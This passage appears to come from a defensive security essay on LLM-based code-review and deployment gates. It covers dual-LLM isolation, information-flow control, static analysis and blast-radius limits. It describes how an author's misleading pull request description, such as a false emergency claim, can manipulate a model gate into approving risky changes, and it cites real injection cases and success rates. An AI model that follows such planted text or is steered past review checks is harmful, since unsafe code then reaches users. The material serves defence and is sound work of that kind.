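One of these is the *dual LLM pattern*, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text, has no tools, and returns an answer. Ordinary software can check that the answer has a permitted form. It can also store the answer in a variable that the privileged model passes along without seeing it.

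*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds *constrained decoding*, which restricts the quarantined model's output to a fixed format. At the shop, a quarantined model could read the description and answer "urgent" or "not urgent". The gate would receive the code and this one answer, which cannot carry an instruction from the description.

This strongly protects an agent, because an attacker who wants to steal a key has to specify which tool to use, what to take and where to send it, and a choice between two answers can't convey those details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The most an attacker can do with a malicious file is get it included by mistake, which they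 could also have done by supplying a real invoice.

The same restriction protects a gate much less. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so an answer with two possible values carries at most one. One bit is too little to direct a theft, but it is enough to select "urgent", which is all this attack requires. The dishonest developer also has no legitimate way to get the same result, because her change isn't an emergency.

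Limiting what the quarantined model's answer can do makes it safe. Suppose the model can answer only "add a review" or "nothing to add", and the policy combines this answer with the code-only decision under the one-way rule. An attacker who dictates "nothing to add" gets the decision the code would have received anyway, so controlling the answer gains him as little as it did in the invoice example.

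### Plans fixed in advance

In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, an agent chooses its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss, so text in the calendar can't add a step or redirect the email, though it can change the email's contents.

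Most gates already work this way. The CI/CD pipeline fetches the change, asks the model for a label and acts on it, always in that order. The plan already includes a step that deploys urgent changes quickly, so an attacker only has to influence the label, which is as exposed as the contents of the email.

In *code-then-execute*, the agent writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) follows this pattern. A program for the shop might use a quarantined model to check whether the description reports an emergency, and choose the fast route if it does. The program would run exactly as written, but a change falsely described as an emergency would still take the fast route. To prevent this, the system needs a rule about which data may influence the choice of route.

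### Tracking where data came from

*Information-flow control* supplies such rules. It attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from that data. In the simplest scheme for integrity, the labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted, and combining them works as follows:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

One untrusted input therefore makes the whole result untrusted, as under Biba's low-water mark. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks these labels and uses ordinary code to check them before an agent takes a consequential action. If fast deployment requires a trusted answer, an "urgent" answer derived from a description is untrusted, and the check rejects it however convincing the description was.

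FIDES's protection comes from its policy check. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, FIDES stopped every injection attack when suitable policies were on, but it and all the other designs in the comparison let attacks through when the policies were off. With policies enforced and GPT-4o as the model, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, because hiding untrusted data in variables left the agent free to act. The attacks were attempts to misuse an agent's tools, so the results don't measure how well the method would protect a label.

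A gate would also have to avoid *endorsing* data (raising its integrity level) based on its type, as FIDES can. Endorsing a yes-or-no answer is reasonable when the danger is a hidden instruction, because the answer can't contain one. But in a gate, the answer could repeat the author's claim of urgency, and endorsing it would mean treating that claim as a trusted fact.

Two labels are too coarse for a gate because the diff is also U, so a strict check would block every approval. One remedy, which would need testing, is to label each result with the sources it depends on, and to give any combined result the union of its inputs' sources. The policy could allow a LOW label that depends only on code and platform facts, and allow the fast route only if the claim of urgency depends only on the incident system. A label derived from both the diff and the description would carry both sources, so it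 could not be used to waive review.

The labels must also carry through the policy's own logic. When the policy approves a change because the answer was LOW, the approval contains none of the description's words, so a tracker that followed only copied text would fail to link the approval to the description.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted data away from the planning model. Like earlier work, it assumes that the user is trusted. That assumption suits a personal assistant, but in a deployment pipeline the trusted party has to be the team that runs the gate. If a builder gave that role to the change's author, the system would mark the author's description of the change as trusted, and tracking untrusted data would not protect the deployment decision from it.

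### One false emergency in each design

Suppose the developer calls the thirty-day log-in an urgent fix for lost shopping baskets. The table applies the reasoning above to each design, assuming every part works as intended and the policy sends urgent changes down the fast route.

| Design | What the false claim can affect | Route for the false emergency | Route for a real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that reads everything | The model's judgment of both risk and urgency | Fast, if the model believes the claim | Fast, if the model believes the claim |
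| Code-only gate | Nothing | Normal | Normal |
| Quarantined reader that can answer "urgent" | The answer | Fast, if the reader believes the claim | Fast, if the reader believes the claim |
| Quarantined reader that can only add checks | Whether the change gets an extra check | Normal | Normal |
| Plan-then-execute, with the route taken from the label | The label, but not the order of steps | Fast, if the model believes the claim | Fast, if the model believes the claim |
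| Origin tracking, with a policy on urgency | An untrusted value that the policy refuses | Normal | Normal |

The last two columns match in every row. When text is the only evidence of urgency, a design that stops the false emergency also slows the real one.

### Who can declare an emergency

Real emergencies need evidence that the author can't create just by writing text. A team can include urgency in the authenticated facts, a, and open the fast route only when an on-call engineer approves it or an incident record supports it. The case for this again rests on design reasoning, and experiments have not yet measured how well it works for LLM gates.

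The pipeline should confirm that a change has been approved as urgent by querying the duty roster or incident system directly, using the approving engineer's logged-in account. A comment reading "approved as urgent" or a "hotfix" label is not enough, because neither proves that someone with authority put it there. The approving engineer should not be the author of the change. Her approval should name the exact commit and expire after a short time, so that it can't cover code added later or be reused after the emergency ends.

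An incident record usually contains free text, which is as untrustworthy as the description of a change. A policy can instead rely on narrower facts, such as whether the incident is open, who declared it and which service it affects. If the record concerns the shop's payment service and the diff edits session settings, the pipeline can reject the match between them without calling a model.

A diff submitted during a real incident may not fix it. An attacker might wait for an outage and submit a harmful change as the fix. Urgency should therefore shorten the wait, but someone should still check that the code is safe. For example, the shop could let an authenticated emergency skip the day-long canary but still require a second engineer to read the one-line diff.

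The text can also fool a person. If the on-call engineer approves because the description is convincing, then a depends on m, and the text has influenced the decision through her. Isolation as defined above misses this because it holds a fixed. Costa and colleagues warn that requests for confirmation can lead to fatigue and expose people to social engineering, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about tired or overloaded reviewers. An incident that a monitoring system opened before the pull request existed is better evidence than her approval, because what the author wrote later can't have caused it.

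The delay can be short. If an engineer takes ten minutes to confirm a fix for a flaw that exposes every user, that adds about 0.17 to the exposure measure used earlier, while a day-long canary would add about 24. The shop would still need a backup for nights when the on-call engineer doesn't answer.

### What the gate loses

How much a gate loses without the description depends on whether the description can change the right decision. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to contain. For a gate, this means asking whether two changes with the same code and authenticated facts could deserve different treatment because of true information in their descriptions.

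A new checkout page is low risk if customers can't see it yet and high risk if they can, but the diff may not show which is true. Wu and colleagues give a similar example of a commit that said only "fixed #2574", where the linked issue gave an explanation missing from the code. A gate that reads only code would have to treat such changes cautiously and send more of them to people.

A team can recover some of this information from systems that already hold it. The service that controls which features customers see can report whether the new page is switched on, the test system which tests ran, and the deployment tool whether it has an earlier version to return to. These sources are better than a description because even an honest author may misremember a setting.

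The purpose of a change is harder to replace. No system records that the developer raised the log-in period because customers had complained, or whether she considered stolen laptops. But false statements about purpose are also the hardest for models to detect, as Zhang and colleagues found with commit messages.

Hiding the text also removes evidence against a change. Claude Code rejected one of Alexopoulos and colleagues' changes only when its description made a false claim, and a code-only gate would have let that change through. The one-way rule would keep that evidence, along with any honest warning from the author, so it is the better choice for most teams that can afford a second model call. Full isolation is simpler to build and check, and it suits a public project where outsiders could use the text-reading half to delay other people's work.

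In either design, the description can no longer exempt a change from review, but the person who reviews a held change can still read it to help with the review.

### Checking workflows for leaks

A team that has removed the pull request description from its prompt may accidentally put it back months later. *Static analysis*, which examines a program without running it, can help catch this by tracing data from a *source*, such as a pull request's title, to a *sink*, such as a model's prompt. These tools inspect the code that builds the prompt and don't search descriptions for attacks.

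The rule from sisaku-security is a narrow example of such a check. It covers four prompt settings in three specific tools for running AI agents, and raises a warning if a workflow inserts an untrusted field directly into one of those settings. It would miss a script that collects the description and sends it straight to a model provider. It also accepts a prompt that contains only an issue's number and an instruction to fetch the text.

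Daelman describes a workflow from Google's Gemini CLI project that stored the issue's title and body in environment variables and then placed those variables in the prompt. Aikido's test attack against this workflow succeeded. The sisaku-security rule would have raised no warning, because it accepts environment variables and the Gemini tool isn't on its list. Aikido has published its own rules for Opengrep, an open-source scanner, so that other teams can look for the same weakness in their workflow files.

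In July, GitHub announced in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) that its analysis engine can look for system prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript. Developers put standing instructions in the *system prompt*, which is one part of the model's input. A gate normally inserts the description elsewhere in the input, so a team should test whether the check covers its own code.

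GitHub has also released a public preview of a scanner for AI applications. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub tratta gli agenti AI come software vulnerabile*, it uses language models and doesn't rely on static analysis alone. It checks pull requests for ways untrusted information could reach a model with access to tools, data or company services, for leaks of sensitive information, and for agents with more power than they need. Teams have to turn it on separately. Its findings are advisory, so they don't stop a merge, and it skips pull requests from forks and from Dependabot.

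The scanner could help a team building a gate, but its stated focus is on what a model can reach, so it may rate a dangerous label-only gate as harmless. Its builders also face the problem of prose in the diff, because the scanner uses models to read proposed code. GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, which documents a related feature, explains that the feature's engine uses specialised prompts and ignores instruction files in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md. Ignoring these files closes the configuration-file route that worked so well in *GitInject*.

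The shop could write a stricter rule for its own pipeline, with every field in m as a source and any step that can approve a change or choose its route as a sink. Under isolation, the tool should find no path between them. Under the one-way rule, it should find paths only through the text-reading half and the line of code that picks the stricter decision. Static analysis can miss text that an agent fetches while running, so the shop should also save the exact input of each model call and search it for the description.

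## Limiting what a wrong classification can do

Even a gate that never reads the description will misjudge some code, so a team has to plan for wrong labels as well as try to prevent them. Suppose the online shop's gate wrongly labels the thirty-day log-in LOW. Other controls in the pipeline may still stop the change from reaching customers, but only if whatever misled the gate doesn't defeat them too.

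### What the gate can do with its answer

Vercel's classifier has no tools, and its answer can lead to only two actions, an approval or a warning comment. An attacker who controls the model therefore can't use it to steal a key or rewrite the main branch.

Limits of this kind contained the February attack on Datadog. According to Hamsen and colleagues, the attacker ran commands in a workflow whose token could write to the repository. But company-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could alter release tags, and stopped workflows from approving pull requests. The attacker managed only a harmless commit on a side branch.

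A team with an LLM gate can't fully adopt the rule against automated approvals, because its gate exists to approve pull requests. The team can limit approval permission to one small service that runs the decision policy. An attacker who takes over any other workflow then can't approve a pull request, but one who misleads the gate can still get one approved.

Even when a model can take only a few actions, a wrong classification can do as much harm as the most permissive of them allows. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes Diff Vader, an AI reviewer at the backup company Rewind that can approve changes but can't merge them. A person has to merge any change written by software, but GitHub may automatically merge a change written by a person, so Diff Vader's approval can still be the last step before the merge.

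Vercel's system falls back to human review if the model fails or returns an invalid answer. The company calls this "fail-open", although in security that term usually means a control lets everything through when it breaks. The fallback is sensible, but it doesn't catch a false LOW, because LOW is a valid answer.

### Fixed rules that override the label

Rules about file paths and sizes apply no matter how convincing the description is. Vercel has two such rules, a 100-file limit and CODEOWNERS paths. Rewind's policy file requires a person to review changes to authentication, secrets, encryption and anything that determines who may approve future changes. CODEOWNERS protects the policy file itself. A model proposed the sensitive paths for each repository, and people then corrected each list.

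Adams and colleagues report that RADAR also excludes some sources of changes. It permanently blocks particular runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas, and it excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names so that automation doesn't change the test system without human oversight.

Size is a poor guide to risk. North points out that a twelve-line database change can take down production, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. Diff Vader's limit of about 10,000 lines therefore only reflects how much a reviewer can take in. The thirty-day log-in change would pass any size limit, and a path rule would stop it only if somebody had listed the settings file.

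### Author eligibility

Vercel's rule against automatically approving first-time contributors' changes also covers placeholder accounts. RADAR's author rules are stricter, and software-engineering interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. Such rules stop outsiders who want to act quickly, but a patient attacker can qualify. For example, a contributor is no longer a first-time contributor after one accepted change. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite the backdoor that a trusted maintainer planted in XZ Utils, a data-compression tool. An attacker who steals an account also gains its owner's good record.

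In July, GitHub (2026) announced that it now holds suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator with write access approves them in an authenticated web session. This prevents a thief who has only a stolen access token from approving a run, but it doesn't stop one who controls the collaborator's browser.

### Caps and pause controls

RADAR limits how many diffs each runbook can land per day, with caps from 10 to 2,000. If a runbook goes wrong and nobody notices for two days, it can land at most 20 bad changes under the lowest cap and 4,000 under the highest. Approved diffs from bots wait for a set time before landing, so a person can still reject them. Meta can also pause any use of RADAR that causes a safety incident.

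These controls suit runaway automation better than a deliberate attack, which may need only one change. RADAR has no daily cap for human authors.

Limiting the number of attempts would hinder an attacker more. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that prompt injection succeeds against Claude Haiku 4.5 58.4% of the time within ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 8.4% of the time, so allowing only one would reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of about seven. RADAR has a partial version of this limit, since it doesn't automatically review a human-written diff that has already been rejected. But attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the reviewer, as Alexopoulos and colleagues stress, and then submit only the attempt that works.

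Vercel also set conditions for ending its experiment, including a revert rate above 5.1%, three times its usual 1.7%. At 400 pull requests a week, that means about 20 reverts instead of the usual 7. This threshold would detect a gate that had become much worse in general, but one malicious change would add at most one revert to the count.

### Rollback and the audit record

Gradual rollout and automatic rollback work only on faults that show up in the metrics. A rollback also restores the old code without undoing what the new code did. If the shop returns to one-day log-ins, customers who logged in under the faulty version may stay logged in for the full thirty days unless the team also ends their sessions. For the same reason, North treats a change to how long the company keeps backups as harder to reverse than a change to a feature. If a language model judges the canary, it should receive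 only the measurements, because the description that misled the gate could mislead it too.

An audit record can help the team find other bad changes, though it can't stop the first one. Rewind logs the verdict, rationale, risk grade, test results and merge for each pull request. When an incident report mentions a pull request, Rewind's system flags whether the AI approved it. Vercel keeps the classifier's rationale and evidence.

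Neither company mentions keeping the exact text the model received. Without it, the team may be unable to tell what misled the gate, since the description may have changed. A useful record would contain:

- the model's complete input, including any hidden characters, and its unedited answer
- the versions of the model, prompt and decision policy
- the commit hash, the authenticated account and the resulting action

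The team should store this where the change's author can't edit it. After an attack, the team could then rerun the gate on its past approvals without the descriptions, and have people examine every change whose label rises to HIGH.

### Is the worst case one low-risk pull request?

A fully compromised model would label an attacker's risky change LOW, and the change would then be approved automatically. Phamous and colleagues overlook this when they argue that such a model can't cause serious harm because the worst case is the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request.

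The controls Vercel describes do not limit an attacker to one wrong approval. Vercel mentions no cap on automatic approvals per author or per day, and an attacker can reuse text that has worked. An approved change could also make the next approval easier if it altered the gate's prompt or the workflow that runs the gate. The classifier is meant to label infrastructure changes HIGH, but an attacker who can manipulate it could make it mislabel them, so only a CODEOWNERS rule would reliably protect those files.

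A more accurate worst case is that, until somebody notices, any change is approved automatically if it touches fewer than 100 files, avoids the protected paths and comes from an account Vercel trusts. That is still much better than giving an agent production keys. The damage depends mostly on what the protected paths leave out.

### Controls that fail together

Several controls may depend on the same fact, such as who owns an account. If that fact is false, they all fail at once.

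| What goes wrong | Controls it can defeat together | Controls that may still work |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over an employee's account | Author eligibility, the "Verified" mark, identity checks in that person's browser | Approval by a second person, protected paths, gradual rollout |
| A description is misleading | The gate, any other model that reads it, and sometimes a human reviewer | Path and size rules, author eligibility, a code-only check |
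| A flaw leaves the metrics unchanged | The canary, automatic rollback, alarms based on reverts | Protected paths, review of the code |
| The policy accepts a false claim of urgency | Review and gradual rollout, if the fast route skips both | Confirmation from the incident system |
| A change alters the pipeline's own rules | Any later check that those rules control | Owners' approval under the base branch's rules |

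Rewind's risk assessment lists thirteen ways Diff Vader could fail and rates the remaining risk of each as low or minimal. North says the company accepted the high-impact ones because each would require "several independent safeguards to fail at once". These safeguards may not be independent. More than a dozen specialist reviewers examine each change, but they form one system that runs as an add-on to Claude Code, so they may all miss the same problems a model misses. An author can also answer a finding by explaining why it isn't a problem, and the bot won't raise a resolved point again. One persuasive reply could therefore clear a finding that several reviewers would otherwise have supported. The fixed path rules are more independent because an author's explanation can't affect them.

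### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a harmful change has to get past k checks. The probability that it passes all of them is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses | 1 missed) × … × P(k misses | all earlier checks missed).

If the checks are independent, each factor is that check's own miss rate m, and the product is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ. Otherwise, this product can be badly wrong.

Vercel's classifier labels 8% of security changes LOW. Suppose a path list covers 75% of security changes. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly, 0.08 × 0.25, or 2%, would get past both. But the classifier probably does best on files with obvious names such as "login", which people also remember to list. If all its mistakes were in unlisted files, the path list would catch none of them, and the full 8% would get past both.

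For two checks whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the exact formula is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

Two models that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but about 6% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

That correlation comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

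n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄),

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. For these three models it gives about 1.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem when nine models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts about 0.04. Some items are harder for every model, but that explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Neither experiment involved code, so the exact correlations may not carry over to a deployment gate.

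Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, as do more accurate models. But in Hossain and colleagues' test, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for Google's models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. By the formula above, a model that errs 8% of the time and a weak one that errs 34% of the time would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two strong models. However, if either model could hold a change, the weak one would probably send many more harmless changes to reviewers.

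Misleading text can remove the advantage of a second model. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, five weaker reviewing agents, built on models from five companies, were often fooled by the same kinds of claim, which relied on facts outside the diff. The benchmark kept only changes that at least one of two of these models had already approved, so it exaggerates those two models' failures. The models differed more on harmful changes with emotional descriptions, of which Grok Code Fast rejected 10% and DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%. A second model may therefore protect against some misleading descriptions but add little protection against others.

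Two models that read the same description can make correlated errors even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful changes with honest descriptions and 50% of those with misleading ones, and that 10% of harmful changes have misleading descriptions. Each model then misses 9.5% overall, so if their errors were independent, 0.9% of harmful changes would get past both. If an attacker always writes a misleading description, 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, get past both. Withholding the description from one of the models and following the one-way rule would help more than adding another model that reads the same text.

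### Human review as another layer

Phamous and colleagues call mandatory review "theater" because 52% of reviews "produced nothing", meaning the reviewer approved the change without comment or documentation. But a reviewer who carefully reads a sound change may leave the same record as one who never opened it. The figure also can't show whether the prospect of review discourages people from submitting bad changes.

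Vercel has better evidence that review can fail. One rollback during the experiment involved an incident, and a person had reviewed and approved the change after the classifier labelled it HIGH. Adams and colleagues note that experts examined the incidents in Meta's data, and they seem to mean that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Intercom's argument is weaker. North reports that all of the company's past outages followed changes that people had approved, but this would be true wherever people approve every change.

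Reviewers may also do better when they have fewer changes to review. After Vercel made review optional for low-risk changes, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5. The share of reviews that raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the new warning comments on HIGH changes may explain part of the increase. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of HIGH changes, a similar share to before.

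Human reviewers also read the author's description. *SEVRA-BENCH* cites a case in which a reviewer raised a possible leak of sensitive data, but the concern was dropped after the developer defended the design as intentional. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, and according to Alexopoulos and colleagues, some got past its reviewers. A human reviewer may therefore make the same mistakes as the gate, but can also question the author or notice that a change is out of character.

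The human check is more independent if the reviewer reads the diff before the description, the label and the model's rationale. Otherwise, agreement between people and the gate is hard to interpret. North reports that people who also reviewed changes approved by Diff Vader agreed with about 99% of the approvals, but the bot posts its verdict on the pull request, where they could read it first.

People can also review a random sample of the changes that the gate has labelled LOW. If they review a share s of these changes, the chance that they review at least one of an attacker's n changes is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With a 5% sample, that chance is 5% for one change and about 64% for twenty. A reviewer could still miss the problem, but an attacker can't lower the chance of selection by rewriting the description.
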